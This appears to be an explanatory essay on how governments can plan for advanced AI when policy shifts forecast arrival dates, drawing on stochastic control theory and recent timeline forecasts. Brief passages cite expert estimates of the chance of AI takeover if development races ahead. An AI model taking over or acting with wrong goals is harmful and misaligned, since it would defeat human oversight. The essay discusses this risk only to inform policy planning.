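# Planning for Advanced AI When Policy Changes the Forecast

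## The planning problem: AI forecasts that depend on policy

Governments that want to prepare for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) look to forecasts of when it will arrive. Safety testing, worker retraining and treaties take years to set up, and the time left determines which to start first. But the same governments also restrict, license and subsidise the AI industry, and a strong enough measure changes the arrival date, so the forecast that justified the measure no longer applies.

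Engineers and economists study problems like this using stochastic control, the mathematics of choosing actions over time in a partly random system that responds to those actions.

### What forecasters expect

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs arrives by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. People tend to quote the median, which is 2034 here, but the outer dates matter just as much to a planner, since arrival after 2045 is about as likely in this forecast as arrival by 2027.

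Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for an "Automated Coder", AI good enough that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focused in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on a more demanding milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. All of them now expect this milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

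Other groups ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, runs separate questions for a weaker and a stronger version. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey wave that included AGI timelines. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasting groups, the institute defines AGI as AI that beats a professional in the top tenth across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, asks about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which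 machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of the latest AI Impacts survey.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central date | Forecast made | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 | August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 | August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
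| Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 | August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, all authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | July 2026 | Metaculus |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 | Metaculus |
| AI Impacts respondents | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | December 2024 | Portfolio |
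| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 | Lee |
| AI Impacts respondents | Automation of every occupation | 2098 | December 2024 | Portfolio |

Differing definitions explain much of this spread. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected every occupation to be automated 56 years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and the surveyors say they do not know why the gap is so large. Some forecasters give no definition at all. The last prediction for the coming year in the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is simply "AGI 2027", and Lee asks how anyone will score it.

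Different definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast the same milestone in the same month with the same model, but their medians still differ by more than two years. The late ends of their ranges differ far more. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after April 2030, while Lifland's equivalent date is October 2070. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

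The forecasts also change quickly, and lately they have moved towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in August it moved to November 2027. The largest recent shift followed a report of 5 November by METR, an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but did not move as far as the AI Futures Project, and puts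 the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

The late medians come from the expert panel and the AI Impacts respondents, who answered before METR's report, and AI Impacts' surveyors think their sample contains too few people from the leading companies. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. This is a reason to lean earlier than 2050, but a weaker reason to settle on 2027, because 18 months of benchmark results and product releases do not test anyone's view of the last steps to AGI. The earlier review in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly found that every group had shortened its estimates and none looked especially reliable.

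### How policy moves the date

In a simple example with made-up dates, ministers believe that companies, left alone, will build a Superhuman AI Researcher in December 2027. They agree with other governments on a twelve-month halt to the largest training runs. The halt works perfectly, so the milestone arrives in December 2028. The original forecast was not mistaken, because it was for a world without the halt.

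Now suppose that, before the decision, the ministers had asked a forecaster for her expected date, and that she thought the halt had an even chance of going ahead. Her answer would be the average of the two:

0.5 × (December 2027) + 0.5 × (December 2028) = June 2028.

No available policy leads to June 2028. If the ministers prepare for that date and then decide against the halt, their safeguards will come six months late. If they impose the halt, they will have rushed for no reason. Her forecast is unconditional, meaning that it averages over whatever policies may follow. The ministers needed two policy-conditional forecasts, each stating what would happen if they adopted a named policy. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about forecasts in government, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance.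 They recommend asking instead how timelines change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive if governments halt its development can mislead planners. Governments may be more likely to halt AI development in worlds where it is already going alarmingly fast. Someone who forecasts the arrival date *given the news that* a halt has happened would then lean towards early dates, and a careless reader could conclude that halts bring AI forward. Planners need to know the causal effect of the halt on the date, holding fixed everything that led up to it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates these two questions and treats both as open problems for automated forecasters. AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research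 Institute tested them about a year earlier.

Governments can affect when advanced AI arrives in several ways. The most direct is to limit compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. A government might cap the compute used in a single training run or the total that one company may use. The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the AI Futures Project now simulates the leading company's training run step by step, partly to predict the effect of policies that reduce compute. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model above some threshold, so the pace of AI development depends partly on how quickly the licensing office works. A pause stops a class of work entirely for a time. Subsidies for chip factories, power plants or research speed up development, and a government may well be paying them while it debates a pause.

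Export controls limit which chips developers in other countries can buy. In November 2026 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, stopped shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its restrictions, according to a report in The Verge archived by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). A day later the same ledger recorded a Bloomberg report that Nvidia chips without approval for export to China had turned up in at least two Chinese data centres. So governments can and do restrict chip exports, but it is hard to know how much this slows developers down.

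A government or a group of companies can combine these measures to control when AI above a stated capability is developed, which is now called pacing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading laboratories to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. By early December, Amodei had written a second essay on what legislation should contain, and OpenAI had proposed a metric that could help with pacing, as thezvi reported in *AI #197*. Lifland and colleagues follow their November forecast with a plea to pause or pace frontier development. If governments took this advice, the milestone would probably not arrive in 2027, but that would not be evidence against the forecast.

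### The parts of the problem

In stochastic control, the *state* is whatever the planner would need to know about the present in order to predict what comes next: how capable the best AI is, say, and how many chips the developers own. The *control* is what the planner chooses, which here is policy. *Noise* is the part of the outcome that chance decides afresh in each period, such as an unexpected algorithm or a fire at a chip factory. An *unknown parameter* is a number that stays fixed and governs how the system responds, but whose value the planner does not know. The parameter that matters most for AI policy is the policy effect, the amount by which one unit of a policy changes capability growth. Together they give the next state:

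x(t+1) = f( x(t), u(t), θ, e(t) )

where x is the state, u the control, θ the unknown parameter, e the noise and t the period.

A planner should distinguish noise from an unknown parameter. Both make the future uncertain, but one can learn a parameter by watching the system and cannot learn next year's noise. For example, the year of progress at nearly twice the old rate in METR's November report might have been luck, in which case growth should fall back. Or the process itself might now run faster, in which case growth should stay high or rise. Under even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, a speed-up from AI as large as the one the project inferred from METR's estimates had less than a 4% chance. The project looked for what was wrong with the model, including its parameters, and moved its forecast dates rather than attributing the result to luck.

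The planner also has to decide how far ahead to commit. A fixed plan sets every action in advance. For example, it might cap training compute from January 2028 to December 2030, whatever happens. A rule ties the action to what the planner observes, so the cap might start when AI systems complete weeks-long software projects on their own. Sarma and colleagues propose that observation as a trigger, along with the automation of more than half of AI research. They want it to prompt a review of the government's assumptions rather than a cap.

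In theory, the best rule does at least as well as any fixed plan, since a planner can always pick a rule that ignores the observations. A rule also suits a range of dates as wide as the one in the table. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes 2027 and has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. But someone has to measure the rule's trigger, and AI is hard to measure. Sarma and colleagues note that the leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. A rule that waits for a signal can also act too late if progress is fast once the signal appears.

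Besides changing growth, policy can change the probability of harm at a given level of capability. A law that forces developers to secure their data centres may make advanced AI less dangerous without changing when it arrives. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes the world will do better than that, but still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic policy responses. These are one expert's judgements and are not based on observed frequencies, but they show that he thinks the danger depends on policy, just as the arrival date does.

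Policy also changes what the planner learns. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027 after METR published, because Anthropic had given outsiders access for 11 weeks. Publication did not make Anthropic's models any more capable. A government that required such access from every developer would give planners more information, whether or not it slowed any developer down. Other policies leave the planner with less to observe.

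### A running example

A one-period example is enough to compare ways of planning. Let y be the growth in AI capability over the period, and let

y = 10 − b × u + e.

Growth would average 10 if the government did nothing. The control u is the amount of restraint the government applies, b is the policy effect, and e is noise that averages zero. The government wants growth of 6, and its loss is the squared distance from that target, (y − 6)². A miss of 1 gives a loss of 1, and a miss of 2 gives a loss of 4. The target is above zero because the government wants some of what AI offers, and below 10 because it cannot prepare for that much growth at once.

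These numbers are all invented and describe no real policy. The choice of squared loss is debatable because it makes growth of 4 as bad as growth of 8. Someone who fears catastrophe from fast progress would reject that, and so would someone who thinks the main danger is losing the benefits.

The simplest way to choose u is certainty-equivalent planning: replace each uncertain quantity by its expected value, then choose the policy that would be best if that value were certain. Suppose the government's expected value for b is 1. Setting b to 1 and e to 0 gives y = 10 − u, so the loss becomes

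(10 − u − 6)² = (4 − u)².

This is smallest at u = 4. Growth is then exactly 6 and the loss is zero.

The zero loss comes from the substitution. If b is 0.5, the same restraint gives growth of 8 before noise and a loss of 4. If the government takes into account that it does not know b, whether u = 4 is still the best choice depends on which quantities are uncertain and on the shape of the loss function.

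The recipe is also harder to apply to real timelines because it uses the expected value, or mean, while forecasters usually publish medians, and "the central forecast" could refer to either. The two are far apart in Lifland's August forecast. His median date for the Automated Coder is January 2030, but a 10% chance of a date after October 2070 is enough to put the mean at least two years later. If he allows any chance that the Automated Coder never arrives, the mean is infinite.

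It is nonetheless one of five main views on how to plan. The others are to prepare for many arrival dates, to act cautiously when a policy's effect is uncertain, to act partly in order to learn, and to set limits that hold even in the worst case. People often choose different views because they disagree about whether delay lowers the total risk, how far policy can change the pace of AI, and whether forecasts stay reliable once policy responds to them.

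## Plan on the central forecast

In the 1950s, the economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved that planning on a single forecast, though usually a simplification, is exactly optimal for one large class of problems. The case for certainty-equivalent planning naturally starts with their result because it covers problems in which the planner's actions change what happens next.

### The theorem of Simon and Theil

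Simon's theorem came out of factory planning. Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, describes how the US Air Force and Navy funded a team at the Carnegie Institute of Technology to work out how much a firm should produce, how many people to employ and how much stock to hold without knowing future demand. The team needed a rule that a middle manager could work out in a few hours on a desk calculator and that someone without mathematical training could recalculate in five minutes each month. Simon showed in 1956 that if costs are quadratic, meaning that they rise with the square of the error, the manager needs only the expected value of demand and can ignore the rest of its probability distribution.

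Theil had published a similar result in 1954 and later generalised Simon's. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) shows that, under certain conditions, the best first action is the one the planner would choose if every uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. The theorem covers only the first action because the planner will know more by the time of the second. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil describes the calculation in two steps. The planner first maximises as if there were no uncertainty, then replaces the random variables in the answer with their expectations.

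*"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) gives the precise assumptions: the loss is quadratic, the state responds linearly to policy and to outside forces, and the shocks are normally distributed with a mean of zero. The first step then doesn't depend on how the outside forces behave, and the second doesn't depend on what the planner wants. This would let a government's forecasters predict algorithms and chip supply without knowing the ministers' aims, and let its ministers choose a response to each possible prediction without studying the probabilities.

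### Policy can change growth without defeating the method

In the running example, growth is y = 10 − b × u + e and the target is 6. Suppose the government knows the policy effect b, and the noise e averages zero and has variance s². The loss is

(y − 6)² = (4 − b × u + e)² = (4 − b × u)² + 2 × (4 − b × u) × e + e².

The middle term averages zero because e does, and the last term averages s². So

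expected loss = (4 − b × u)² + s².

The government can make the first term zero by choosing u = 4/b, and nothing it does affects the second. If b is 1, the best restraint is 4, however large the noise is. At that level of restraint, the expected loss is 1 with noise of +1 or −1, and 9 with noise of +3 or −3. In either case, moving u to 3 or 5 would add 1 to the expected loss.

In this example, planning on the central forecast is optimal even though growth depends on policy. So the fact that policy changes the forecast is not by itself a reason to reject the method. But the planner needs a central forecast *for each policy*, which here is 10 − b × u. An unconditional forecast, like the June 2028 date in the earlier example, would still mislead the planner, and so would a whole probability distribution that averaged over policies.

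The same holds when decisions repeat and each period's result carries over to the next. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* tests this on a system in which 90% of any deviation from the target persists and both deviations and interventions add to the loss. The best rule is to apply a correction of about 0.52 times the current deviation. QuantEcon computed the rule at 80 noise levels, starting from zero, and it was the same at all of them, although the loss rose in proportion to the variance of the noise.

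### When the planner cannot see the state

So far the government has known what growth would be without restraint. In practice it sees benchmark scores, company reports and the results of outside evaluations, all of which are noisy. Engineers handle this with linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, usually shortened to LQG:

x(t+1) = A × x(t) + B × u(t) + w(t)

m(t) = C × x(t) + v(t)

Here m is the measurement, and w and v are normally distributed noise. The planner never observes the state x directly. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) sets out the standard solution. The planner computes the expected state given everything observed so far, then applies to that estimate the rule that would be best if the state were visible. Under the *separation principle*, solving the estimation and control problems separately solves the whole problem.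 The Kalman filter does the estimating. It predicts the next measurement, compares the prediction with the actual measurement, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. The fraction is larger when the measurements are more reliable.

Suppose the forecasters estimate that growth without restraint is 10, new tests indicate 12, and the two estimates are equally reliable. The filter averages them to get 11. With b = 1, the government needs restraint of 11 − 6 = 5. A government that trusted the tests less might estimate 10.5 and choose restraint of 4.5, but it would calculate restraint from its estimate in the same way. The remaining uncertainty increases the expected loss but does not change the decision.

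This works because the planner knows the policy's effect and can subtract it from the measurements. The error in its estimate is the same size under every policy, so the planner has no reason to choose a policy for the sake of a better estimate.

### Six conditions, and how AI breaks them

The theorem and the separation principle depend on six conditions.

1. The dynamics must be linear, so that an extra unit of capability or restraint always changes the result by the same amount. This fails if AI does much of the research that improves AI. Suppose next year's capability is the square of this year's, and today's is equally likely to be 2 or 4. In two years it will be 16 or 256, an average of 136, but a planner who starts from today's mean of 3 predicts 81. Arrival dates cause trouble even when growth is steady. If a milestone is 30 units away and growth is equally likely to be 5 or 15 a year,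 it arrives in six years or in two, which averages four. At the average growth rate of 10 it arrives in three. A planner in the running example should therefore ask forecasters about growth and not about dates.

2. The loss must be quadratic. Suppose instead that the government fears fast progress and counts growth above the target as four times as bad as growth below it. Let b be 1 and the noise +2 or −2 with equal chance. Restraint of 4 now gives an expected loss of 10. The best choice is 5.2, which gives 6.4. The government deliberately aims below its target, and the noisier growth is, the further below it should aim.

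3. The noise must simply add to the outcome, and policy must not change its size. A halt to large training runs might. Researchers would go on finding better algorithms during the halt, and nobody could be sure how far capability would jump when companies started training again. If restraint makes growth harder to predict, the best u is below 4. If it makes growth easier to predict, say because developers have to announce large runs in advance, the best u is above 4.

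4. The planner must know the policy effect. As Hansen and Sargent note, Simon's and Theil's planner knows the whole model and is ignorant only of the random shocks. No government knows the effect of its export controls that well. When b is uncertain, stronger restraint also widens the range of possible results, which changes how strong the policy should be.

5. The planner must not face binding limits or irreversible steps. A limit does no harm in a single period: if the law allows restraint of at most 3, then 3 is the best choice with or without noise. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) proves this for a one-step problem and extends it to longer horizons only for part of the range of states. A regulator that might be unable to contain a large jump next year has a reason to restrain more this year, even if the *average* jump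 is well within its powers. An irreversible step is more serious. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that define it, no government can recall every copy. Planning on the mean leaves out the value of waiting for better information before allowing that.

6. The planner's actions must not affect what it learns. A halt to the largest training runs also prevents evaluators from studying the models that those runs would have produced, so it is partly a choice about information.

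The fourth condition fails for almost every AI policy, and several others often fail with it. Planning on the mean can still be useful if it is only slightly wrong. Malinvaud (1969), in *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, showed that the theorem holds approximately when the loss is not quadratic or the dynamics are not linear, provided the functions involved are differentiable. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch and almost quadratic near its lowest point, so planning on the mean is nearly right when the uncertainty is small.

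The uncertainty in AI timelines is large, since Lifland's August forecast alone spans decades. With a range that wide, mistakes can lead to large losses. In one example from the lecture notes *Certainty equivalence*, an unknown quantity nearly always equals −1 but on rare occasions is so large that its mean is 0. Of the planner's two options, the one that would be better if the quantity were 0 leads to almost three times the loss of the other.

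### When the policy effect is only an estimate

The best modern defence of certainty equivalence concerns the fourth condition. Suppose the government estimates the policy effect as 1, treats that as certain and sets u = 4. If the true effect is b, growth misses the target by 4 × (1 − b), apart from noise, and the loss is

16 × (1 − b)².

If b is really 0.9, the loss is 0.16, and if b is 0.8, it is 0.64. Doubling the error quadruples the loss, so the loss curve is almost flat near the best policy and small errors cause very little loss.

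Mania and colleagues proved that this holds much more generally, for linear systems with many variables that run indefinitely, whether or not the planner can see the state. The performance loss from certainty equivalence, or acting on estimates as though they were true, grows with the square of the estimation error. They compared this with a method by Dean and colleagues that guards against errors in the model, and whose guaranteed limit on the loss grows in direct proportion to the error. Quadrupling the data typically halves the estimation error, which cuts the guaranteed limit to a quarter under certainty equivalence but only to a half under the method by Dean and colleagues. Ignoring the uncertainty is therefore the better policy once the planner has enough data.

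With less data, the comparison reverses. Mania and colleagues can guarantee that the system stays stable only if the error is much smaller than Dean and colleagues require, and they conclude that guarding against errors is important when uncertainty is moderate. To see how instability arises, suppose any excess over the target carries over to the next year, and each year the government, assuming that b is 1, applies enough restraint to remove all of it. If b is really 3, an excess of 1 becomes −2 the next year, then 4, then −8. The government alternates between restraint and subsidies, each stronger than the last, even though it follows its model every year.

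The size of error that is safe varies from case to case. If a policy has almost no effect, an equally small error is the difference between a system the planner can steer and one it cannot. Mania and colleagues also cite a classic result by Doyle, who showed that LQG control has no guaranteed margin for error in the strength of the control. This is a weakness when planning AI policy, because b is hard to estimate.

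A government could also learn the policy effect as it goes. In *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, Simchowitz and Foster (2020) studied a planner that sees the system's state but doesn't initially know how the system responds to its actions. They measured *regret*, which is how much worse the planner does in total than one that knew the best rule from the start. In their method, the planner estimates how the system responds, follows the rule that would be best if the estimate were exact, and adds small random changes to its actions. It re-estimates after periods that double in length and makes the random changes smaller over time. Total regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. If it were 10 after 100 decisions, it would be about 100 after 10,000, so the average per decision would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. They also proved that no method can make regret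 grow more slowly than the square root.

The random changes are essential. Suppose capability follows x(t+1) = a × x(t) + b × u(t) + noise, and the planner always sets u to −0.5 × x. The planner can then estimate only a − 0.5 × b from the data. This equals 0.5 both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 1.2 and b = 1.4. Years of data would not distinguish these two worlds, even though they call for different policies. The planner has to depart from its rule occasionally to find out which world it is in. Dual control addresses how much it should sacrifice to learn this.

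These results help governments less than they help engineers. The guarantees apply after many decisions, to a system whose response stays the same, and Simchowitz and Foster also assume that the planner starts with a rule that keeps the system stable. A government that revises its AI policy every quarter makes only four decisions a year, and AI itself changes how quickly AI research responds. The loss is still flat near the best policy, so a government can safely plan as if its estimate were right when it is off by a tenth, but not when it doesn't know whether a policy works at all.

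### Forecasting and planning again each period

In practice, planners don't have to follow one forecast for years. Theil's planner follows a rule rather than a fixed plan. Each period, the planner makes a new central forecast, works out the best sequence of actions, and carries out only the first. The Carnegie team's monthly recalculation worked the same way.

Suppose growth without restraint starts at 10 and shifts every year by a permanent shock of +1 or −1, with b = 1. A fixed plan of u = 4 in both years has an expected loss of 1 in the first year and 2 in the second, because the shocks accumulate. A government that re-plans also begins with 4, as Theil's theorem implies. If growth in the first year is 7, the government infers that the shock was +1, so it forecasts 11 for the second year and raises restraint to 5. Re-planning reduces the second year's expected loss from 2 to 1.

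This makes the method much more attractive for AI. If a government had fixed its plans on Kokotajlo's median early in 2026, those plans would have been out of date by August. A government that re-planned every quarter would have adjusted as his median changed, but only if it had chosen measures it could revise that quickly. An agency can change a licensing threshold within months, but renegotiating a treaty takes much longer.

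Re-planning can also lead a minister to remove restraint by mistake. After a year of restraint at u = 4, growth is about 6, and a forecaster who extends the trend will predict 6 again. A minister who compares that forecast with the target may decide restraint is no longer necessary, remove it, and get growth of 10. To avoid this, the forecaster has to keep policy in the model and report what growth would be at each level of restraint.

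Starting again each year also doesn't correct the method's loss function, which is wrong from the beginning. The government that considers fast growth four times as bad as slow growth would choose 4 instead of 5.2 every year.

### Two governments with different information

All of this assumes a single planner, or several who share everything they know. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed how much depends on that assumption. His example has linear dynamics, quadratic loss, normally distributed noise and two decision-makers who want the same thing.

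Put in terms of AI, let x be the distance between actual capability and the level that two governments both want. The first government has inspectors in the laboratories and sees x exactly. It can change x by an amount u₁, but this is costly. The second government sees the result only through a noisy measurement and then applies a correction u₂, which costs nothing. They cannot communicate. Their shared loss is

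k² × u₁² + (x + u₁ − u₂)²,

where k² sets the price of the first government's action.

A single planner would do best with a linear rule, in which the response is proportional to the estimated problem. Witsenhausen proved that the two governments can do better with nonlinear rules. Suppose x starts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, and k² is 0.04. The best pair of linear rules gives an expected loss of about 0.96. If the first government instead moves x to +5 whenever it starts above zero and to −5 whenever it starts below, the second government only has to tell +5 from −5. It can nearly always do this despite the noise, and the expected loss falls to about 0.40. Researchers have since found better rules, but after more than half a century nobody has found the best one.

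The first government's action here changes the state and also lets the other government learn what the state is. The same could happen between the United States and China. A country that holds its developers to one of a few published compute ceilings may be easier for the other to read than one that constantly makes small adjustments, even if the adjustments fit its own forecast better. Even if each government had an excellent central forecast, planning on it separately would waste much of what they could achieve together.

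Real governments also have conflicting aims and may want to mislead each other, which makes the problem harder. But if both want the same outcome, sharing their measurements removes the difficulty. In Witsenhausen's example, the second government would then know x exactly and could correct all of it without penalty, so the expected loss would be zero.

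## Prepare for the whole range of arrival dates

Safeguards for advanced AI need to be ready before it arrives. Finishing them a year early costs a little more than necessary, but finishing them a year late may make them useless. Squared loss is therefore the wrong measure here, because it penalizes both errors equally. The planner needs the whole distribution of arrival dates, not just its mean.

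### Two years or ten

Suppose advanced AI will arrive in either 2 years or 10, with equal chance, and society needs 5 years to prepare. A planner who relies on the mean of 6 years expects to finish a year early, but there is a 50% chance that AI arrives three years before preparation is finished.

Let L be the loss if AI arrives before society is ready. At a cost of c, the government can adopt a policy that adds 3 years to either date. AI then arrives in 5 years or 13, and society is ready in both cases, though only just in the first.

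expected loss without the policy = 0.5 × L

expected loss with the policy = c

The policy is worth buying if c is less than half of L. If L is 100, the government should pay up to 50. A planner who used the mean would pay nothing, because the society expects to be ready in 5 years and the mean arrival time is already 6 years without the policy, compared with 9 with it. Like most insurance, the delay may turn out to be unnecessary, in this case half the time.

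The length of the delay matters too. Adding 2 years gives arrival in 4 years or 12, so society is still unready half the time and the government's effort is wasted. If partial preparation has some value, short delays also help. For example, if each missing year of preparation adds a third of L to the loss, each of the first three years of delay reduces the expected loss by a sixth of L.

The government could instead pay for a crash programme that cuts preparation from 5 years to 2. This would also save half of L, even if policy cannot slow AI down. But such a programme may not exist for the earliest dates. thezvi has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) likely to go well if developers build it in 2027. If there is no such plan, only delay would help in the earliest cases.

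### Ord's case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that well-informed people disagree so much about AI timelines that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of years. Many of those people also have broad distributions. When Ord wrote, for example, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

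Ord translates this into US presidential terms. Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 35% chance of preparing for the right one.

Ord warns against two mistakes he expects from ministers. One is to hear that the range is wide and pick whichever date in it they prefer. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away, which probably won't happen until AI is already transforming the world. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify.

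Ord has nearly the opposite advice for people who already work on making AI go well. They may be doing too little to prepare for AI arriving late. By 2035 today's leading companies may have failed, and China may have built its own advanced chip industry, so plans for that case should depend less on who is in charge now. There would also be time for slow projects such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

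Ord's median estimate is 2038 for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, so it keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for early arrival.

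The 80% figure depends heavily on the distribution of arrival dates. Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of arriving within five years should count the same book at half its value. METR's November report moved several forecasters toward earlier dates. A slow project can still be the best choice at half its value if the alternatives are much worse.

### Bets that pay only if AI comes soon

In *What if the timelines are correct?* (March 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried about policies that are worthwhile only if powerful AI arrives soon. He had so far advocated what he called "no regret" actions, which he thought useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040: independent testing of AI systems, better monitoring of the economy, more chip factories and power plants, and stronger security at AI companies. He thought these would almost certainly not be enough if it arrived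 in late 2026 or 2027.

The measures that might be enough are ones governments could regret. Clark's examples include security so strict that it makes work at AI companies unpleasant, and compulsory outside testing before release. He also considers dramatic demonstrations of how people could misuse AI. If AI came late, the first two measures would have slowed progress and might have provoked a backlash, and the demonstrations would have made policymakers less likely to listen next time.

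The two-date example suggests that a policy the government will regret half the time is still worth adopting if it costs less than half of L. That cost includes the backlash, which is probably the hardest part to estimate. The prospect of regret isn't enough reason to reject a policy, since the government could also regret rejecting it.

### How to optimise against a random date

Economists have a general method for such problems. Cottle Hunt and Caliendo (2022), in *Timing Risk*, explain how to plan for an event that happens once, at an unknown date, or never. Their examples include a household waiting for an inheritance and a worker whose government may cut pensions. Applied to AI, the planner chooses a path of preparation to maximise

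∫ [ S(t) × w(t) + φ(t) × V(t, k(t)) ] dt

over the planning period. Here S(t) is the probability that AI has not arrived by date t, and w(t) is the rate at which society gains or loses before arrival, including what it spends on preparation. The chance per unit of time of arrival at date t, as judged today, is φ(t). The amount of preparation in place by then is k(t), and V is the best result society can achieve from that date onwards with that much preparation.

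The planner works backwards, first finding the best response after AI has arrived for every possible arrival date and level of preparation. The date is then no longer uncertain, so this is an ordinary planning problem, and its solution gives V. The planner next chooses how much to prepare in each year, knowing what the preparation would be worth at each arrival date. It follows this path until AI arrives and then switches to the response for that date. Cottle Hunt and Caliendo show that the plan is time-consistent, meaning that the planner has no reason to abandon it just because time has passed without AI arriving.

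S(t) works as a discount. If advanced AI has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't already arrived, a benefit ten years from now that depends on its absence counts for about 60% of its value. The rate can also vary over time. On Astral Codex Ten's forecast, such a benefit counts for half its value in 2034 and a quarter in 2045. Ord's calculation for his book applies the same discount to a single project.

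In the two-date example, S(t) is 1 for the first two years, one half from then until year 10, and zero afterwards. Suppose the government can build only one of two safeguards, each useful only if it is finished before AI arrives. The first takes a year and is worth 4. The second takes five years and is worth 7. A planner who expects AI in 6 years chooses the second, since both would be ready in time and it is worth more. Multiplied by S(t) at its completion date, the second is worth only 3.5, while the first is still worth 4, so the first is better. If the second were worth 10, it would win by 5 to 4 despite a one-half chance of being late.

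Finding the best policy for each possible arrival date and averaging them fails, because each of those policies assumes that the government knows the date. If AI were sure to arrive in 2 years, the best delay would be 3 years, as long as the loss from delaying was less than L. If AI were sure to arrive in 10 years, the best policy would be no delay. The average is a delay of 1.5 years, after which AI arrives in either 3.5 or 11.5 years. Society is still unready half the time, and it also bears the loss from delaying.

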